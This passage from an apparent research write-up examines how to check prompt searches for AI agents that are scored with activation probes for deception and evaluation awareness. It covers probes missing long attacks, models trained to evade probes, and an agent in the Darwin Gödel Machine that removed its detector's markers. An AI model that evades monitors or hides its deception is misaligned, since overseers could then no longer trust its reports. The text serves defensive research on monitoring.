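| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
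| Attention in training, highest token counts in use | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The first two probes work quite differently, but at least 87% of the long attacks must have got past both. A scaffold can easily lengthen the input in the same way by adding retrieved documents, tool output or old conversations. If a search scored with the linear probe favoured scaffolds with more context, an attention probe held out as a check could also show an improvement that had not happened.

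Avoiding this problem is possible but takes care. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, and judging each prompt by its single highest-scoring token produced far too many false alarms. The windowed probe did well on long prompts without training on any, but still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method was best under every distribution shift. A developer should therefore test each held-out readout on conversations as long as those the winning scaffold produces, which may be much longer than the original ones.

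A language model that reads the text may be a more independent check than a second probe, but its accuracy depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.1% of the long attacks, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%. Tools that read activations in different ways can also fail together, as probes, J-lens scores and activation oracles all did on Donnelly and colleagues' model with hidden evaluation awareness. Kowalski and colleagues' four kinds of readout all detected little of a concept that a model had tried to suppress, but their agreement did not reveal whether the concept was hidden or absent. Every activation readout will also miss a decision that a scaffold moves into a call nobody records.

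### Output confidence as a common cause

Two readouts can also agree because both track how confident the model is in its next word. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied linear probes that predict a model's error on each token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's scores correlated with the actual errors at 0.514, but this fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

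These probes predicted errors, not deception, so the percentage may be quite different for a lie detector. But the same thing could easily happen in a prompt search. An instruction to answer firmly might raise the model's confidence and so improve its scores on two deception readouts without changing how often it lies.

A developer can test for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two readouts A and B agree once confidence C is held constant:

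ρ(A, B given C) = (ρ_AB − ρ_AC × ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AC²)(1 − ρ_BC²)).

If two readouts correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the model's confidence, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is only 0.22. Most of their agreement then comes from confidence, which a developer could have measured without any readout. Controlling for confidence can also remove too much, because lying may itself make a model less confident, and that part of the signal is real.

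The signal that remained depended heavily on the model. At about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 had a controlled correlation of 0.263 and Llama 3.2 had 0.091. A developer who moves a scaffold to another model, even one of the same size, therefore can't assume that a readout will work as well there. Carmichael also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels. That probe scored close to zero, so the remaining signal in GPT-2 was not an artefact of fitting a probe.

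### Whether evasion carries over, and whether ensembles help

In studies that deliberately trained models to evade probes, the evasion carried over to other probes to different degrees. Gupta and Jenner found that models trained to evade a linear probe that averaged over tokens also evaded probes at other layers and several other types of probe, but not probes that used attention or the highest token score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that evasion learned against one type of probe mostly failed against the others. McGuinness and colleagues found that combining probes from several layers reduced evasion but did not eliminate it.

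None of these results comes from a search for better agent prompts, and they don't identify one safe type of held-out readout. A readout that is hard to evade on familiar text may still fail when the context changes. Attention probes resisted evasion in Gupta and Jenner's experiments, but the one that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed most long attacks.

An ensemble, which averages several readouts, removes only the errors that its members don't share. If K readouts each have error variance v and their errors correlate at r, the average has error variance

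v × (r + (1 − r)/K).

With v = 1 and r = 0.5, ten readouts reduce the variance to 0.55, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. In the earlier search over seven candidates, scoring with those ten readouts would raise the winner's true gain from 0.96 to 1.09, or to 1.29 if their errors were independent.

Wehner and Fritz also found mixed results when they trained Gemma to be less toxic. In one method, probes ranked the model's answers and the model learned to prefer the less toxic ones. Held-out probes then had an AUROC of 0.938 when one probe did the ranking and 0.994 when ten did. In the other method, the probe score was a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning, and ten probes had no advantage (0.943, against 0.947 for one). Each condition had a single noisy run. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can train new probes afterwards. In a prompt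 search, each readout added to the score also leaves one fewer to hold back for checking the result.

### Controls for the search itself

Even a held-out readout with independent errors can't show why the winner improved. To find out why, the developer needs other searches and prompts to compare the winner with.

The first comparison is between the selected rewrite and unselected ones. Suppose the original prompt leads to false reports in 40% of runs, the average rewrite to 30%, and the rewrite with the best readout score to 25%. Rewriting then accounts for ten points of the improvement, and selection by the readout accounts for five. Xiong and colleagues did not make this comparison, although they could have done so with their seven rewrites per prompt. An experiment needs about 1,250 runs of each prompt to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 30% versus 25%.

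A second control is to repeat the search with a meaningless readout. Mody and colleagues' search lowered the score along a random direction as much as along the evaluation-awareness direction, so a large fall in a score may show only that the search can move activations. A probe fitted to shuffled labels, as in Carmichael's test, is a slightly stricter placebo because it is fitted the same way as the real probe. If the real readout makes the agent more honest and the placebo doesn't, the readout contributed to the improvement.

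A third control scores candidates on task success alone. Wehner and Fritz found that the held-out probes' AUROC was 0.866 when a text classifier ranked the answers and no probe took part in training, lower than after training with a probe. Without that comparison, readers might have attributed the probes' loss of accuracy on the probe-trained models to optimisation against the probe. A prompt search scored only on task success could likewise damage a readout by changing the length or style of the conversations.

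### A new probe and tests with known answers

A held-out probe fitted before the search may fail on the winning prompt only because that prompt changed the activations. To check, the developer can run the prompt, use the job records to label its reports true or false, and fit a new probe to half of the runs. If the new probe finds the lies in the other half and the old one doesn't, the activations still contain information about whether a report is true, but the old probe no longer detects it reliably.

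The new probe's training examples have to be varied and include lies told under the winning prompt. If every false report concerns a refund, the probe may learn to recognise refunds rather than lies, so the developer should test it on kinds of jobs absent from its training data. If the new probe fails, the result is hard to interpret, because there may be too few lies to learn from or a linear probe may be unable to detect them.

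Sometimes the old probe only needs a new threshold. Suppose honest reports score 0 on average and lies score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest reports and catches 75% of lies. If a new prompt lowers every score by 1.5, the same threshold catches only 20% of lies, although the probe separates lies from honest reports as well as before. Moving the threshold to 0.83 restores the 75%. Wehner and Fritz believe a similar shift occurred in their penalty-based training, where scores fell but toxic examples still ranked above harmless ones. A search that selects for fewer flags would reward this shift as if the agent had become more honest.

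New probes worked well in two studies that trained models towards better behaviour. Wehner and Fritz's new probes had AUROCs between 0.926 and 0.992 after training with probes, and those in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* were nearly as accurate as on the original models. New probes were less reliable on models deliberately trained to evade probes. Gupta and Jenner, McGuinness and colleagues, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues all found that such models could evade new probes whose training data contained no examples of the evasion. All of these studies changed the models' weights, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes* trained and tested its new probes on texts from the original probe-training data. A prompt search would need to test new probes on conversations produced with the winning prompt.

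Tests with known answers are the strongest check because they don't depend on activations. The developer can plant jobs that are certain to fail and count how often the agent reports success. MASK does something similar for honesty in general. Such a test must measure the behaviour that matters. After training against updated probes, the models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes* explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, so counting refusals would have missed the fall in harmful answers. Grading only harmfulness would not have shown how many of the new answers were disrupted text.

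For evaluation awareness, researchers have no planted job to count. The nearest substitute is a model that developers have trained to show through a visible habit when it thinks it is being evaluated, such as the section sign in Donnelly and colleagues' work. A readout that fails on such a model deserves little trust. Even a readout that succeeds may still fail on a model whose awareness arose naturally.

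### How often to consult a held-out readout

A held-out readout stays independent of the search only while nobody acts on its results. If a developer sees a bad result, changes the proposer's instructions and runs the search again, the developer has used the readout to guide the search, even though no program added it to a score. The same is true if a good result persuades the developer to continue. By Dwork and colleagues' argument, ten pass-or-fail results can make the worst-case risk of being misled about a thousand times higher.

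Repeated checks can change which readout one should hold back. In the invented pool of 1,000 prompts, 100 are dishonest and do better at the task than the honest ones. Readout A misses 10% of the dishonest prompts and readout B misses 40%. Their errors are independent, and neither flags an honest prompt. The search makes 60 independent draws.

| Scoring readout | Held-out readout | Searches with an evasive winner | Searches whose evasive winner also passes the check | Evasive share of winners that pass |
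|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 24.9% |
| B | A | 91.4% | 9.1% | 51.4% |

A developer who runs one search and gives up if the winner fails should save the better readout for the check, because that halves the risk of accepting an evasive prompt. If the developer instead repeats the search until a winner passes, saving the better readout for the check roughly doubles the risk, as the last column shows. The check still rejects most evasive winners, but a search scored by the weaker readout rarely produces an honest winner to accept instead.

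Published evaluations also reuse their tests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* used one set of prompts to choose which version of each less harmful model to analyse and a separate set to test it. For honesty, it chose the version with the highest MASK score and reported that same score, measured on 100 prompts. If it had chosen among ten equally good versions with independent noise, selection would have added about seven points to the score. The reported gains were 16 to 28 points, so most of the improvement is probably real.

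Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in automated search. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They believe a large early improvement came partly from lucky random seeds, and the final designs improved less on test data than on the search score. In another search, for difficult test prompts, the score counted a missing response as a success, and some winning prompts were so long that they crashed the server.

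They advise starting with a small search, watching measures that the search does not optimise, fixing whatever makes those measures lag behind, and only then running a larger search. This is sensible, but the extra measures gradually become part of the search because the developer makes changes in response to them. The developer therefore needs two sets of held-out readouts, one for finding faults along the way and another to use once, at the end.

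### Measuring how one search affects the other readouts

A proposal made in the discussion of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* would measure how much error two readouts share. Researchers would take models with known hidden misbehaviour and several methods of detecting it, then train against one method. They would measure how much less often the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. Repeating this for each method would show which methods fail together.

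The second measurement has to use only the misbehaviour that remains after the search. Suppose an agent lies in 40 of 100 runs and a held-out readout flags 38 of the lies. After the search, the agent lies in 10 runs and the readout flags 5. The number of flags has fallen by 87%, partly because the agent lies less often and partly because the readout now catches only half of the lies, down from 95%.

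Wehner and Fritz ran a small version of this test, with toxicity as the behaviour. But their held-out probes were all of the same type and read the same layer as the training probes, so we can't tell from their results whether an autoencoder or an activation oracle would have done better.

The proposal is about training, but it would work just as well with the weights frozen. Researchers would run six kinds of prompt search. Four would each include a different readout in the score, one would include a placebo instead, and one would score task success alone. Running each kind five times would make 30 searches. A table would have a row for each search and a column for each readout's recall on the remaining lies. A held-out readout would be a good check on a scoring readout if its recall fell no further than in the search on task success alone.

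### A protocol for a prompt search

The steps below combine these checks with the safeguards from earlier experiments. "Direct" evidence comes from searches over prompts or programs, and "indirect" evidence comes from training weights or from testing probes without a search.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect tasks with known answers, including some that tempt the agent to lie. Divide them into separate sets for search, selection and final testing. | Direct: scores on reused validation data were too high in several prompt searches. |
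| 2. Record activations on the model's server and keep the probe, threshold and scoring code out of the scaffold's reach. | Direct, from one clear case: an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector needed. |
| 3. Test every readout on long and multi-turn conversations, and on the exact model the scaffold will call. | Indirect: Kramár and colleagues on context, Carmichael on differences between models. |
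| 4. Choose held-out readouts of different kinds. Compare their errors with the scoring readout's on labelled runs, and check how far both follow output confidence. | Mostly argument: the comparison of errors follows from the arithmetic, and the confidence result concerns a different kind of probe. |
| 5. Give the proposer coarse scores, without token-level flags. | Theory only: it should slow evasion, but may also slow honest improvement. |
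| 6. Run a small search first and use the first group of held-out readouts to find faults. | Direct, but from practical experience with AlphaEvolve, not a controlled comparison. |
| 7. Run the full search alongside a placebo readout and a search on task success alone. Compare the winner with unselected rewrites. | Direct for the placebo, from Mody and colleagues. Indirect for the search on task success, from Wehner and Fritz. The need for unselected rewrites is an argument from selection. |
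| 8. Read the winning prompt, then delete its instructions one at a time and measure behaviour as well as flags. | Direct for flawed text-based rewards, from Biddulph and Carroll. Untested for internal readouts. |
| 9. Run the final tests with known answers. | Indirect but strong: in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, fixed probes reported complete success while harmful behaviour continued. |
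| 10. Fit a new probe to the winner's own labelled outputs. | Indirect and mixed: new probes worked after training for better behaviour, but less reliably on models trained to evade probes. |
| 11. Consult the last group of held-out readouts once. If the winner fails, do not repeat the search until one passes. | Theory and arithmetic: no experiment has measured the effect in a readout-scored search. |

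The two control searches in step 7 roughly triple the project's cost. A developer who can't afford them should still keep the final tests with known answers and the comparison with unselected rewrites, which needs no further search. For evaluation awareness, where step 9 has only imperfect substitutes, the placebo search is more valuable, and the developer should drop it last.
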